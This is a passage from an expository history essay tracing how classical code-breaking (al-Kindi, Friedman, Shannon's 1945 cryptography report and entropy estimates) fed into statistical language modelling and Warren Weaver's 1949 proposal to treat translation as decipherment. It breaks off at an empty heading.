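# Translation as code-breaking: the cryptographic roots of statistical language modelling

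## Ciphers, code-breaking and language models: the basic ideas

In March 1947 Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to a colleague that an article in Russian was "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols." Weaver's memorandum *Translation* (1949) reprinted the letter and proposed that computers might translate using code-breaking methods.

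Computers now translate using statistics. Translation programs, speech recognisers and chatbots all use language models, which assign probabilities to sequences of words, and the calculations are much like those used to break ciphers. Kevin Knight, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who has worked on both, calls code-breaking an "intellectual root" of natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. That could mean that the field grew out of code-breaking, or that people noticed the similarity only afterwards. Deciding between these requires some knowledge of how ciphers work and how people break them.

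### Keys and guesses

The plaintext is the original message, the ciphertext is its disguised form, and the key is the secret setting that turns one into the other. A substitution cipher always replaces a given letter with the same symbol. In *Decipherment*, Knight (2013) writes a scrambled alphabet, PLOKMIJNUHBYGVTFCRDXESZAQW, under the ordinary one, so that A becomes P, B becomes L, and HELLO KITTY becomes NMYYT BUXXQ. The scrambled alphabet is the key. There are 26 × 25 × … × 1 such alphabets, about 4 × 10^26, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about thirteen billion years to try them all.

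The method is not limited to letters. Ravi and Knight (2011) replace whole words, so that "the" becomes "crqq" wherever it occurs and "boy" becomes "tmnz". The resulting text looks a little like a foreign language.

Someone with the key can decrypt a message by reversing the substitution, and can be sure of the result. Without the key, they have to infer the message from the ciphertext, which is called cryptanalysis, or code-breaking. In *The Cryptological Origins of Machine Translation*, Quinn DuPont complains that most writers blur the two, though decryption is an exact reversal and cryptanalysis is "a form of intuitive guesswork" that can always go wrong. DuPont therefore argues that Weaver's "cryptographic-translation" idea should be called "cryptanalysis-translation". This seems right, since nobody holds a key that turns Russian into English, and a machine following Weaver's plan has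 to guess.

Code-breaking involves guesswork and can fail, but other people can check the answer. William Friedman, who coined the word "cryptanalysis" and was the American army's leading cryptanalyst between the wars, told his students in 1938 that a valid solution is not an opinion. He wrote in *Military Cryptanalysis, Part I* that two qualified people working separately on the same material should reach practically the same plaintext. He listed decipherments that failed this test, several of them by people looking for signs of Francis Bacon in Shakespeare.

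### Counting letters

The earliest known account of how to break a substitution cipher comes from al-Kindi, a philosopher in ninth-century Baghdad. Western Connecticut State University's *Arabic Analysis of the Alphabet* reprints the central passage in English. Al-Kindi advises counting how often each letter occurs in a fairly long plaintext in the language of the message, then ranking the letters from most to least common. The codebreaker ranks the symbols of the cryptogram in the same way and matches each symbol to the letter with the same rank. This method, called frequency analysis, works because each symbol occurs as often as the letter it replaces.

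Al-Kindi also knew that ranking letters by frequency can mislead in a short text, where a shortage of some letter in one passage doesn't even out in another as it would in a long text. For short messages he turned to which letters can and cannot stand next to each other in the language. If two guesses from the ranking produce a pair that cannot occur, at least one of them is wrong. His remaining method, which DuPont describes, starts from words the message probably contains. An Islamic text is likely to open with "In the name of God, the Compassionate, the Merciful", so a cryptanalyst who finds a stretch of cipher that fits the phrase gets a dozen letters at once.

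His theory was weaker than his advice. He argued that vowels must outnumber consonants in every language because vowels are the material of speech, as gold is the material of cups and crowns, and there is always more gold than there are shapes. But vowels make up only about 38 per cent of the letters in written English.

Knight's tutorial has a cryptogram of 92 letters that shows how these methods work together. Its commonest symbols, in order, are Q L K C D T M Y X; the commonest English letters are e t o a n i r s h. Matching the lists rank by rank gets two of the nine right. The solution goes by another road:

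- K stands alone as a word, so it is probably "a", and Q is probably "e".
- T as "o" puts "ao" in the middle of a word. Knight does not like the look of it and backs up. Y does better as "o".
- RLQQIQ now reads as two unknown letters, "ee", another unknown, and "e". Only a handful of words have that shape ("breeze", "fleece" and "wheeze" among them), and "freeze" fits the rest of the message.
- C passes for "n" for a while, until "repair in" turns into "repair it".

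The message is a joke about a car mechanic who offers to freeze a customer's car until future mechanics learn how to fix it. Each step was a guess, and Knight had to retract some of them.

There is little evidence that al-Kindi directly influenced Weaver, although DuPont's subtitle ("From al-Kindi to Weaver") links them. By DuPont's account, al-Kindi's techniques had limited effect on Western scholarship, and according to Muslim Heritage, the Damascus scholars who set out to find the early Arabic treatises began only in 1979, thirty years after Weaver's memorandum. DuPont also points out that one Arabic term, *at-targama*, covered both cryptanalysis and translation, which is suggestive but does not show that anybody translated by counting letters. *Letter counting* (2012) makes the looser, safer case that cryptology, quantitative linguistics and statistics repeatedly influenced one another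 over the centuries, with all three using tables of letter counts.

### Friedman's statistics

Friedman's contribution was to get information out of a frequency table without guessing what any symbol stood for. His tool was the index of coincidence, the probability that two letters drawn at random from a text are the same. For a text of N letters in which A occurs n_A times, B occurs n_B times and so on, it is

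[n_A(n_A − 1) + n_B(n_B − 1) + … + n_Z(n_Z − 1)] / [N(N − 1)].

If all 26 letters were equally common, the index of coincidence would be 1/26, or 0.0385. (DuPont gives that figure for English, but it is the figure for random letters.) English uses some letters much more than others, and the frequencies in a Crypto Museum table (12.7 per cent for e, 9.1 for t) give an index of about 0.066. Simple substitution doesn't change the index, as the University of Regina's *The Friedman and Kasiski Tests* (2006) notes, because it replaces the letters without changing their counts. An index of 0.066 in a ciphertext therefore suggests a single substitution alphabet, while 0.04 suggests that the sender kept switching between several.

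Friedman's *The Index of Coincidence and Its Applications in Cryptanalysis*, written in 1920, takes this much further. One of its two worked cases is a cipher built from five revolving discs, which could use up to 125 scrambled alphabets. Friedman solved a batch of messages in this cipher without assuming the plaintext value of any cipher letter. According to Michigan Tech, the historian of cryptology David Kahn called the work the most important single publication in the subject.

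The 1938 manual lists four operations involved in nearly every solution: identifying the language of the plaintext, identifying the general type of cipher, reconstructing the key, and reconstructing the plaintext. Friedman adds, in a point directly relevant to Weaver, that some of the analysis, such as frequency studies, requires no knowledge of the language, and that a cryptanalyst can call in a translator afterwards. But in a footnote he discounts stories of people who broke Japanese and Russian messages without knowing a word of either language. He writes that this happens only with extremely simple systems, and that the better one knows the language, the better one's chances. He also says that translating a solved message "is not to be considered as a cryptanalytic process".

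For Friedman, then, the code-breaker's work ends once the Japanese plaintext has been recovered, and translating it into English is a separate job. Weaver's analogy instead treats the Japanese itself as the ciphertext and English as the plaintext. The main question about his idea is whether anything justifies treating a language as a cipher in this way, and Friedman's manual offers no support for doing so.

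### Language models and the noisy-channel rule

A table of letter frequencies is a very small language model. A language model assigns a probability to every sequence of letters or words, usually by predicting each item from the ones before it and multiplying the probabilities. For example, the probability of "been" is the chance that a word starts with b, times the chance that e follows b, times the chance that e follows "be", times the chance that n follows "bee", times the chance that the word ends after "been".

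Long sequences occur too rarely to count reliably, so an n-gram model predicts each item from only the n − 1 items before it. With n = 2 it is a bigram model, and for English letters it fits in a table of 27 rows and 27 columns, one for each letter and one for the space. Knight, Nair and colleagues (2006), in *Unsupervised Analysis for Decipherment Problems*, filled such a table by counting letter pairs in news text and used it on an enciphered encyclopedia article. The news text could be unrelated to the article because different samples of a language have similar statistics. Friedman had shown this to his students for single letters, using 260 War Department telegrams sorted into five sets of 10,000 letters each. In texts of similar character longer than about a thousand letters, each letter makes up nearly the same share of the total.

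Knight and colleagues combine the model with the ciphertext through a piece of elementary probability. Write p for a possible plaintext and c for the ciphertext. The code-breaker wants the p that is most probable given c. Now the probability that p and c occur together can be split in two ways:

P(p and c) = P(c) × P(p given c) = P(p) × P(c given p).

Dividing by P(c) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(p given c) = P(p) × P(c given p) / P(c).

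The ciphertext is fixed, so P(c) is the same for every candidate plaintext and does not affect their ranking. This leaves the noisy-channel rule, which is to choose the plaintext p that maximises P(p) × P(c given p). The name comes from communication engineering, where a channel garbles a message and the receiver has to work out the original from what arrives.

P(p), the language model, measures how plausible the plaintext is as English before anyone has seen the ciphertext. P(c given p), the channel model, measures how likely that plaintext was to produce this ciphertext. Turning the question round lets us learn the two models separately. We can estimate P(p) from any collection of English text, even without a solved message in the cipher.

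A sender enciphers one word with a randomly chosen substitution key, and the result is XYYZ. The word could be "been", "soon", "feel" or "book", because each has a doubled letter in the middle and two different letters around it. It could not be "then", because no key can turn two different letters into the same Y. To turn "been" into XYYZ, a key must send b to X, e to Y and n to Z, which one key in 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 does. The same proportion holds for the other three words. The channel model therefore gives each of the four words the same probability of producing XYYZ, so only the language model can distinguish between them.

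The crudest one just multiplies the frequencies of the letters. With the Crypto Museum table it gives this:

| Candidate | P(c given p) | P(p), per million |
|---|---|---|
| soon | 1/15,600 | 23.7 |
| been | 1/15,600 | 16.2 |
| feel | 1/15,600 | 14.2 |
| book | 1/15,600 | 0.7 |
| then | 0 | 47.2 |
| teea | 1/15,600 | 120.4 |

Of the four real words, "soon" scores highest, with 43 per cent of their total, followed by "been" with 30. But the highest-scoring string overall is "teea", which is not a word. Letter pairs would not help much either, since "te", "ee" and "ea" are all common in English. A model over whole words rules out "teea". A model that also uses the neighbouring words can rank "been" first after "has" and "book" first after "read the".

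More ciphertext helps too, because the same key applies to the whole message. If the next word is XYY, a reader who chose "been" must now read "bee", and one who chose "feel" must read "fee". "Soon" would give "soo", which isn't a word, so it is ruled out. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, later used what he called the redundancy of English to calculate how much ciphertext is needed to leave only one sensible answer.

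In hindsight, al-Kindi's methods can be described in terms of the formula. His ranked letters correspond to a one-letter language model, and his forbidden pairs to a bigram table that records only whether each pair is allowed. However, he did not use probabilities. Anyone who reasons carefully from a disguised message to a hidden one is likely to arrive at something close to Bayes' theorem, so a similarity between two fields is weak evidence that one came from the other.

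Better evidence could take several forms. People or institutions might have linked the two fields, for example if a wartime cryptanalyst went on to build speech recognisers or one agency funded both kinds of work. Mathematical methods might have passed between the fields in writing, in which case the same formula or estimation technique should appear in both, with a traceable route between them. Or researchers might have borrowed only a metaphor, describing Russian as coded English without gaining any technique from the comparison. Knight's list of what language processing owes to code-breaking includes both methods and words. Smoothing, which adjusts counts so that unseen events do not get a probability of zero, is a method. The "decoder" in a translation program may be only a name.

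## 1945–1951: Shannon's cryptography report and language as a random process

Al-Kindi and Friedman used letter counts to solve particular messages. Claude Shannon built a general theory on such counts in *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, a confidential Bell Laboratories memorandum dated 1 September 1945 (Shannon, 1945). He wanted to know how much a cipher can hide from an enemy with unlimited time. The answer depends on the language of the messages as well as on the cipher, so he needed a mathematical description of a language.

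### Language as a set of probabilities

Shannon sets aside the grammar, history and literature of English because a cryptanalyst uses only its statistics: how often letters, pairs of letters, words and phrases occur, and how probable a given word is in a given message. Meaning, he writes, has "significance only in its influence on these probabilities." For instance, the word "ship" is more likely than usual in a message from a naval base.

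Shannon defines a language as a stochastic process, which produces a sequence of symbols according to some system of probabilities. Conversely, any stochastic process that produces discrete symbols "will be said to be a language." This definition includes English, German and Chinese, as well as digitised speech, a digitised television picture and a random string of the letters A to E.

Three years later, Shannon (1948) presented much of this material to communication engineers in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He replaced "language" with "discrete source" and called meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem", a position people still argue about. In the milder 1945 wording, meaning matters if it makes some symbols more likely than others.

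Nobody has a complete list of the probabilities of English, so Shannon approached them in stages, each taking account of more context. He used 27 symbols, the letters and the space, and produced a sample of text at each stage:

| Stage | Rule for the next symbol | How the sample begins |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | All 27 symbols equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ |
| First-order | Normal letter frequencies | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS EU LL |
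| Second-order | Depends on the previous letter | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| Third-order | Depends on the previous two letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE |
| First-order, words | Normal word frequencies | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
| Second-order, words | Depends on the previous word | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

The second-order and third-order rules are bigram and trigram models in today's terms.

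Shannon made the samples by hand. For the first two, he used a book of random numbers, along with a table of letter frequencies for the second. For the letter pairs, he opened a book at random and copied a letter. He then turned to another page, read until he found that letter, and copied the one after it. He repeated this with each new letter, turning to a different page each time. H follows T far more often than W does in English, so it was also far more likely to follow the T he landed on, and he didn't need to count letter pairs. He used the same method for whole words.

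The samples hold together over about twice the range covered by the rule that generated them. In the last one, runs of four or more words fit easily into ordinary sentences. Shannon went no further because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage." Whitfield Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon’s A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, adds that computers have since removed the labour, but the method still fails because even a very large book is too small: a particular pair of words may never occur in it a second time. Smoothing addresses this shortage of data.

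Shannon's samples, later famous as illustrations of information theory, first illustrated what a code-breaker needs to know about English. In 1945 he remarked that the word-pair process was already close enough to English for many cryptographic purposes, since most cryptanalysis relies on "local" structure of two or three words. In 1948 he reprinted the samples with almost the same commentary, but replaced that remark with the statement that a sufficiently complex random process can represent a source satisfactorily.

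The mathematics behind the samples came partly from outside cryptography. Shannon calls his processes "Markoff processes" and refers the reader to a 1938 book by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. They are named after Andrei Markov, who in 1913 classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants. A vowel followed about 13 per cent of the vowels and 66 per cent of the consonants. This is a bigram model with two symbols, 32 years before Shannon's. Markov was interested in probability theory and wanted a real sequence in which each item depends on the one before. Shannon doesn't cite the Pushkin count and seems to have got the theory from Fréchet.

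Shannon's counts came largely from books on ciphers. His 1948 paper took its frequencies of letters, letter pairs and triples from Fletcher Pratt's *Secret and Urgent* (1939), a popular history of codes and ciphers. Its word frequencies came from Godfrey Dewey's 1923 study of English speech sounds. The 1945 report refers to two manuals for methods of breaking codes, Helen Gaines's *Elementary Cryptanalysis* and Marcel Givierge's *Cours de Cryptographie*.

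### Entropy and redundancy

Some sequences are harder to predict than others. To measure this, Shannon takes a set of possible events with probabilities p_1, p_2, …, p_n and computes

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_n log p_n).

With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Shannon called the base-2 unit an "alternative" in 1945 and a bit in 1948. With logarithms to base 10, the unit is the decimal digit, which equals about 3.3 bits. In 1948 he also began to call H the entropy, a word physicists already used for the same formula in the theory of heat, as he had noted in 1945.

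Shannon proves that this formula is the only one, up to the choice of unit, that meets three conditions. The measure must change smoothly with the probabilities. Among equally likely events, more events must mean more uncertainty. And splitting a choice into two steps must leave the total uncertainty unchanged, with each step's uncertainty weighted by how often that step arises. For example, four events with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have an entropy of 1.85 bits. Choosing between the first pair and the second pair, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Choosing within the pair then adds 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.97 bits on average, which gives the same total of 1.85.

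Redundancy is the gap between the highest entropy an alphabet allows and the entropy the language has. Shannon's example is a language with letters A, B, C and D, which occur independently with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

Four equally likely letters would have an entropy of 2 bits per letter, so the redundancy is 0.25 bits per letter. A telegrapher could remove it by sending A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. A long message would then take an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter, compared with 2 for the obvious code (00, 01, 10, 11).

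If all 26 letters were equally likely, English would have an entropy of 4.70 bits, or 1.41 decimal digits, per letter. Shannon estimated the redundancy of English at about 0.7 digits per letter, or 50 per cent, counting statistical structure over about eight letters and leaving out spaces.

Some of Shannon's evidence that English is about 50 per cent redundant came from code-breaking. In a running-key cipher, the sender adds a passage from a book to the message letter by letter, with A as 0, B as 1 and so on, starting again after Z. Cryptanalysts can usually solve such messages and recover both the plaintext and the book passage. A hundred letters of ciphertext are therefore enough to determine two hundred letters of English, which is possible only if English can be compressed to half its length. When Shannon published the 50 per cent figure in 1948, he gave three pieces of evidence for it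 and described this one only as "certain known results in cryptography."

Shannon's other arguments do not depend on a cipher. Vowels make up about 40 per cent of the letters in a passage, but a reader can usually restore them all if they are removed. He therefore suggested deleting the vowels before enciphering a message, which he thought would force an enemy to collect three or four times as much ciphertext. He also compared two extremes of English prose. Basic English, a simplified form with 850 words, has a redundancy of roughly 70 per cent, so messages enciphered from it would be easy to break. *Finnegans Wake* has so little redundancy that a reader struggles to supply even one missing letter, so it would be relatively easy to encipher safely.

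### How much ciphertext is enough

Shannon's cryptanalyst starts with a probability for every possible message and every possible key, then uses Bayes' theorem to revise these probabilities after intercepting a ciphertext. Shannon calls this calculation "the generalized problem of cryptanalysis." It has the same two factors as the noisy-channel rule, but Shannon keeps all the revised probabilities, whereas the rule selects only the most probable message.

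He carried the calculation out for the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. The plaintext came from a book opened at random and began in the middle of the word "increases", with the letters CREAS. These are the percentages that Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), gave for the leading candidates as more letters arrived, using Pratt's tables:

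| Candidate | 1 letter | 2 letters | 3 letters | 4 letters | 5 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAS | 2.8 | 3.8 | 11.1 | 36.7 | 100 |
| PERNF | 2.0 | 8.2 | 43.9 | 63.3 | 0 |
| LANJB | 3.4 | 13.2 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| TIVRJ | 10.5 | 28.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| The other 22 | 81.3 | 46.5 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong answer is the most probable after three letters and after four, since PERN occurs in English words such as "supernatural". The fifth letter rules it out. Shannon measures the uncertainty remaining at each point by the entropy of the probabilities in the column, which he calls the equivocation. Here it falls from 1.41 digits with no letters to zero with five.

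For a cipher with more keys this table would be impossibly long, but there is a short cut. Suppose the cipher has k keys and the code-breaker tries them all on N letters of ciphertext. Only a fraction of all strings of N letters look like English, and the fraction is about 10^(−DN), where D is the redundancy in digits per letter. So about k × 10^(−DN) wrong keys will produce something sensible by luck. That number drops to one when

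N = log10(k) / D,

which is the key size divided by the redundancy. Shannon calls this length the unicity distance. With much less text there are many good solutions, and with much more there is only one.

Simple substitution has 26! keys (26 × 25 × … × 1), about 4 × 10^26. The base-10 logarithm is 26.6, and dividing by 0.7 gives 38 letters. But Shannon's summary gives the logarithm as "about 20" and the distance as about 30 letters. This is a slip, since the report later gives the same key as 26.3 digits. Diffie left the error in the new edition but notes that the right value is about 27. Shannon repeated both the 20 and the 30 in the introduction to the 1949 paper.

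Yet 30 is closer to the truth than 38. Both versions later arrive at 27 letters by a more careful route and say that experiments agree, with limits of 22 and 30 letters in the report and 20 and 30 in the paper. The simple formula goes wrong because a short message doesn't use the whole key. A passage of 27 letters typically contains about 14 different ones. The other 12 could be assigned in any of 12! ways without affecting the message, so the code-breaker has to find only 26.6 − 8.7 = 17.9 digits of key. At 0.7 digits per letter, that takes about 26 letters. It takes slightly more in practice because the first letters have little or no context and so contribute less than 0.7 digits each. The slip happened to reduce the key by about as much as the proper correction does.

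Knowing less about the language makes the distance longer. Shannon drew the curve for a cryptanalyst who knows only the frequencies of letter pairs. The simple formula gives a rough idea of the effect, with the entropies that Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), took from frequency tables:

| What the code-breaker knows | Entropy, bits per letter | Redundancy | Unicity distance, uncorrected |
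|---|---|---|---|
| Only the alphabet | 4.70 | 0 | No solution at any length |
| Letter frequencies | 4.14 | 0.56 | 158 letters |
| Pairs | 3.56 | 1.14 | 78 letters |
| Triples | 3.3 | 1.4 | 63 letters |
| Structure over about 8 letters | 2.35 | 2.35 | 38 letters |

Codes can be broken because languages are predictable, so a codebreaker with a better language model needs less ciphertext. If all letters were equally likely and independent, every key would give an equally plausible message, and no amount of substitution ciphertext would identify the correct key.

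The unicity distance also makes Friedman's rule that a valid solution is not an opinion more precise. Shannon, who also mentions the Shakespeare decipherments, says that a solution is trustworthy if it fits much more text than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if it fits only about that much or less. By that standard, Knight's 92-letter cryptogram is safely solved, but XYYZ is too short to solve.

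### Ciphers and noise

The 1949 paper adds a comparison that is not in the 1945 report. Shannon writes that, to the cryptanalyst, a secrecy system is "almost identical with a noisy communication system." A randomly chosen key changes the message as noise changes the signal on a bad telephone line, and the enemy, like the listener, has to work out the original. In both cases, equivocation measures how much doubt remains. The intended reader has the key, so for that reader there is no noise.

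Shannon gives two differences between enciphering a message and noise on a line. Enciphering is usually more complicated, and the sender chooses one key from a finite set, whereas noise keeps arriving, as if chosen from an infinite set.

The second difference matters a great deal in practice. A code-breaker who works out that X stands for E has learned something about every other X in the message, so a longer message is easier to solve. Someone listening through static can't learn this way, because a crackle over one word gives no information about the crackle over the next. Anyone who treats translation as code-breaking assumes that the disguise, like a key, stays the same throughout and can therefore be learned from enough text.

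Shannon's use of the term "equivocation" shows how ideas moved between his theories of cryptography and communication. In 1949 he presented it as a concept from the theory of noisy communication that also suited ciphers, but his 1945 report had already defined it for ciphers, with no mention of noise. He therefore applied the calculation to cryptanalysis before communication engineering, although the noisy-channel rule takes its name from the latter.

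### The guessing game

Tables of letter frequencies stopped at triples, so Shannon needed another way to measure the longer-range structure of English. He first tried word frequencies, using the linguist George Zipf's observation that the nth most common word has a probability of roughly 0.1/n. He got 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 per letter, but he made another arithmetic error by cutting the list off at word 8,727, where he thought the probabilities added up to one. They reach one near word 12,400, which gives an entropy of about 9.7 bits per word, or 2.2 per letter.

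Shannon's better idea was to use people's knowledge of English. Anyone who speaks the language implicitly knows a great deal about its statistics, and uses that knowledge to correct misprints or finish someone's sentence. Shannon asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and revealed the correct letter after each guess. In a passage about a reading lamp on a desk, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces (69 per cent) correctly the first time. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables.

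In the next version the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Out of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess, eight took two, and only eight took more than five. These numbers contain the same information as the text. A mathematically identical twin of the subject, who would always make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the passage from the numbers alone by guessing that many times at each point. The entropy of the text therefore can't exceed the entropy calculated from how often each number occurs.

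The guessing scores also set a lower limit on the entropy. In Shannon's example, a predictor needs one guess 60 per cent of the time, two guesses 20 per cent, three and four guesses 5 per cent each, and five to eight guesses 2.5 per cent each. The entropy of this distribution, 1.87 bits, is the upper limit. The lower limit comes from the least uncertain language that could give these scores, one where the candidates for the next letter are always equally likely. The letter would be certain 40 per cent of the time, one of two 30 per cent, one of four 10 per cent and one of eight 20 per cent, which gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 bits. The true entropy must be between 1.1 and 1.87 bits.

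For the main experiment Shannon took 100 samples of 15 letters from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. The subject could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. A further test gave the subject about 100 letters of preceding text, and the first guess was then right 80 times in 100. The limits came out as follows:

| Preceding letters known | Lower limit, bits per letter | Upper limit, bits per letter |
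|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| About 100 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English has an entropy of about one bit per letter, which makes it about 75 per cent redundant. He had earlier estimated 50 per cent from shorter stretches of text. Researchers still estimate the entropy of English, now using language models to make the guesses.

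The figures are rough because they come from small samples of one book. The upper limit rises from 2.2 bits with five known letters to 2.8 with six, although extra context can't make a language less predictable. Shannon attributed this to sampling error. He proved the lower limit only for a perfect predictor and used rough calculations to argue that it also held for a human one. The upper limit holds for any predictor, because poor guessing only raises it.

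Shannon's 1951 paper on guessing does not discuss code-breaking, apart from a footnote citing Pratt's book on ciphers. But the guessing experiment grew out of his 1945 report, where he argued that a reader can restore deleted vowels and recommended deleting them to make messages harder for an enemy to decipher.

### Which came first

Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, says that Shannon's theory of communication came out of his work on secrecy. Shannon's 1945 report contains nearly all of his 1949 paper on secrecy and much of his 1948 paper on communication, and its early pages develop the measure of information in order to study ciphers. Because the 1948 paper appeared first, most readers assumed that he had developed the theory of communication and then applied it to secrecy. Shannon encouraged this assumption by describing cryptography, at the start of the 1949 paper,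 as an interesting application of communication theory.

Few people noticed, because the report was hard to find and readers could easily misjudge it. Neil Sloane and Aaron Wyner left it out of Shannon's *Collected Papers*, believing the published versions covered it. Diffie had a copy but took it for the 1948 paper with some cipher examples added, and did almost nothing with it for thirty years.

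The dates support Diffie, who has shown which theory Shannon wrote up first, but they don't settle which he thought of first. In the report, Shannon announces a "forthcoming memorandum on the transmission of information" that will include methods of calculating redundancy. At one point he relies on methods from what he calls the "Information" paper to show that a result is the best possible. He had evidently worked out a good part of information theory already. He later recalled that the two lines of work were inseparable, which fits the report better than a simple order in either direction.

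Both also draw on telegraphy. Shannon opens the 1948 paper by crediting two Bell engineers, Harry Nyquist for papers from 1924 and 1928 and Ralph Hartley for one from 1928. Hartley had proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. Shannon's entropy equals Hartley's measure when all the messages are equally likely, and extends it to unequal probabilities. Telegraphers had also long exploited the statistics of English by giving E, the most common letter, the shortest signal, a single dot.

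Telegraph engineers at Bell Laboratories were also working on ciphers. Hartley and Nyquist were both on the distribution list of Shannon's 1945 report, and Nyquist had connected redundancy with secrecy more than a year earlier, in a May 1944 memorandum called "Enciphering—Effect of Redundancy in Language", which Shannon cites.

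## 1947–1949: Warren Weaver's proposal to treat translation as code-breaking

Shannon's statistics described one language at a time, and he used them to recover English from disguised English. Warren Weaver wanted to use similar methods to translate between languages, and he came to the idea from outside code-breaking. He taught mathematics at the University of Wisconsin until 1932, when he took charge of the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity that funded research. According to Rees (1987), in *Warren Weaver*, he ran the government section for fire control, the aiming of guns and bombs, from July 1940. Bell Laboratories built the section's largest project, an electrical aiming device for anti-aircraft guns. From late 1942 he headed the Applied Mathematics Panel, for which several hundred mathematicians at ten universities worked on military problems. Rees does not mention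 code-breaking among them.

Later writers have linked Weaver more closely to cryptography than he did himself. Locke (1956), who had co-edited the first book on machine translation, credits him with some experience in deciphering codes. DuPont lists the Bombe and Colossus, two British code-breaking machines, among the tools Weaver knew about. Weaver wrote in 1947 that he knew "nothing official" about the new mechanised methods in cryptography but had "guessed and inferred considerable" about them.

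### The letters to Norbert Wiener

He wrote this to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who soon became famous for cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Weaver and Wiener (1947) exchanged three letters on translation between March and May. Weaver began by saying that Julian Huxley, the head of UNESCO, had told him the organisation was appalled by the amount of translation it faced. He asked whether a computer could do some of it, even if only for scientific articles, where words have fewer meanings, and only in clumsy English. He then added the remark about Russian being coded English. Weaver believed that the new code-breaking methods worked even when the code-breaker did not know the language of the message, and he wondered whether they might also work on translation.

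Wiener rejected the idea and did not mention codes. He thought that words in different languages had boundaries too vague, and connotations too extensive, for any mechanical translation scheme to be very hopeful. He observed that Basic English, a possible counterexample, manages with 850 words only by giving extra meanings to words like "get". He considered the mechanisation of language "very premature" beyond reading machines for the blind.

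Weaver's reply of 9 May dealt only with "get". He argued that the two-word combinations ("get up", "get over", "get back") were not very numerous. A computer could take a vocabulary of 2,000 words, treat every possible pair as a single word, and still have only four million entries. He asked whether that was so formidable a number for a modern computer. It was too large for the computers of the time. Andrew Booth, a British physicist who was building a computer at Birkbeck College in London, wrote eleven years later that machines could hold a few thousand computer words, and that one real word might take up several of them (Booth (1958), in *The History and Recent Progress of Machine Translation*). A longer list would not have answered Wiener's objection either, because "get over" can mean to climb across something or to recover from it, and the machine would still need a way to select the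 right meaning.

### The Turkish message

Weaver returned to the subject in his memorandum *Translation*, finished on 15 July 1949, which opens with a story from the war. A mathematician he calls P wrote a message in Turkish, enciphered it as a column of five-digit numbers, and gave it to a colleague who wanted to try out a deciphering technique. The next day the colleague came back with a string of letters and said he had apparently failed. In fact he had recovered the Turkish message, with a few errors and without the right word breaks, although he did not know Turkish and nobody had told him the message was in Turkish.

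P was William Prager, an applied mathematician at Brown University. Weaver had checked the story with him sixteen months earlier in an exchange of four short letters (Weaver and Prager, 1948). Weaver asked whether he had invented the details and whether the matter was secret. Prager confirmed the account and named the solver as R. E. Gilman of Brown's mathematics department. As far as Prager remembered, Gilman's technique used the frequencies of letters and letter pairs in English. When Weaver asked how long the message was, Prager answered that Gilman had insisted on at least 80 letters and that he had given Gilman nearly 100.

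In the memorandum this became "about 100 words", several times as much text, probably because Weaver misremembered. He also wrote that it had not seemed discreet during the war to ask for details, and he presented the use of letter frequencies as his own guess, though Prager had since described the method and offered to put him in touch with Gilman. Readers of the memorandum therefore did not learn that Gilman had used English statistics. Scientific American's *Translating Machines?* (1949), published that December, added to the story. In its version, an "expert" produces 100 words that make no sense to him, and "linguists" discover that they are Turkish. The article also presented the single case as a general finding by wartime cryptographers.

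Gilman's feat is hard to judge. English tables are a poor model of Turkish, so he should have needed more text than someone with Turkish tables. By Shannon's uncorrected formula, even a code-breaker with the right tables, but only for letter pairs, needs roughly 78 letters to solve a simple substitution. Solving a harder cipher with the wrong tables in 100 letters would be remarkable, unless the key was short, as it is in the Caesar cipher. Prager says only that the cipher was not a simple substitution. He also made the job easier by replacing six special Turkish letters with their plain equivalents, which left 23 letters, all in the English alphabet.

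Weaver took the story as a sign that letter statistics are partly independent of the language. One short message is weak evidence for a claim about all languages, and Weaver also described a case that suggested the opposite. In the First World War, he wrote, American cryptographers took weeks or months to work out that a captured message was in Japanese, and then solved it fairly quickly. So the language mattered a great deal, as Friedman had told his students.

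Gilman did not translate anything either. He recovered the Turkish text without knowing that he had succeeded, and only someone who read Turkish could have translated it. John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, argues that the code-breaking view confuses decipherment with translation, an easy mistake when one person does both (Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*). In Weaver's best-known example, deciphering and translating the message would have taken two different people. But Weaver never offered the story as an example of translation. He told Prager that he had no interest in "the cryptographic problem itself" and wanted to know whether written languages share properties that do not depend on the language.

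### Four proposals

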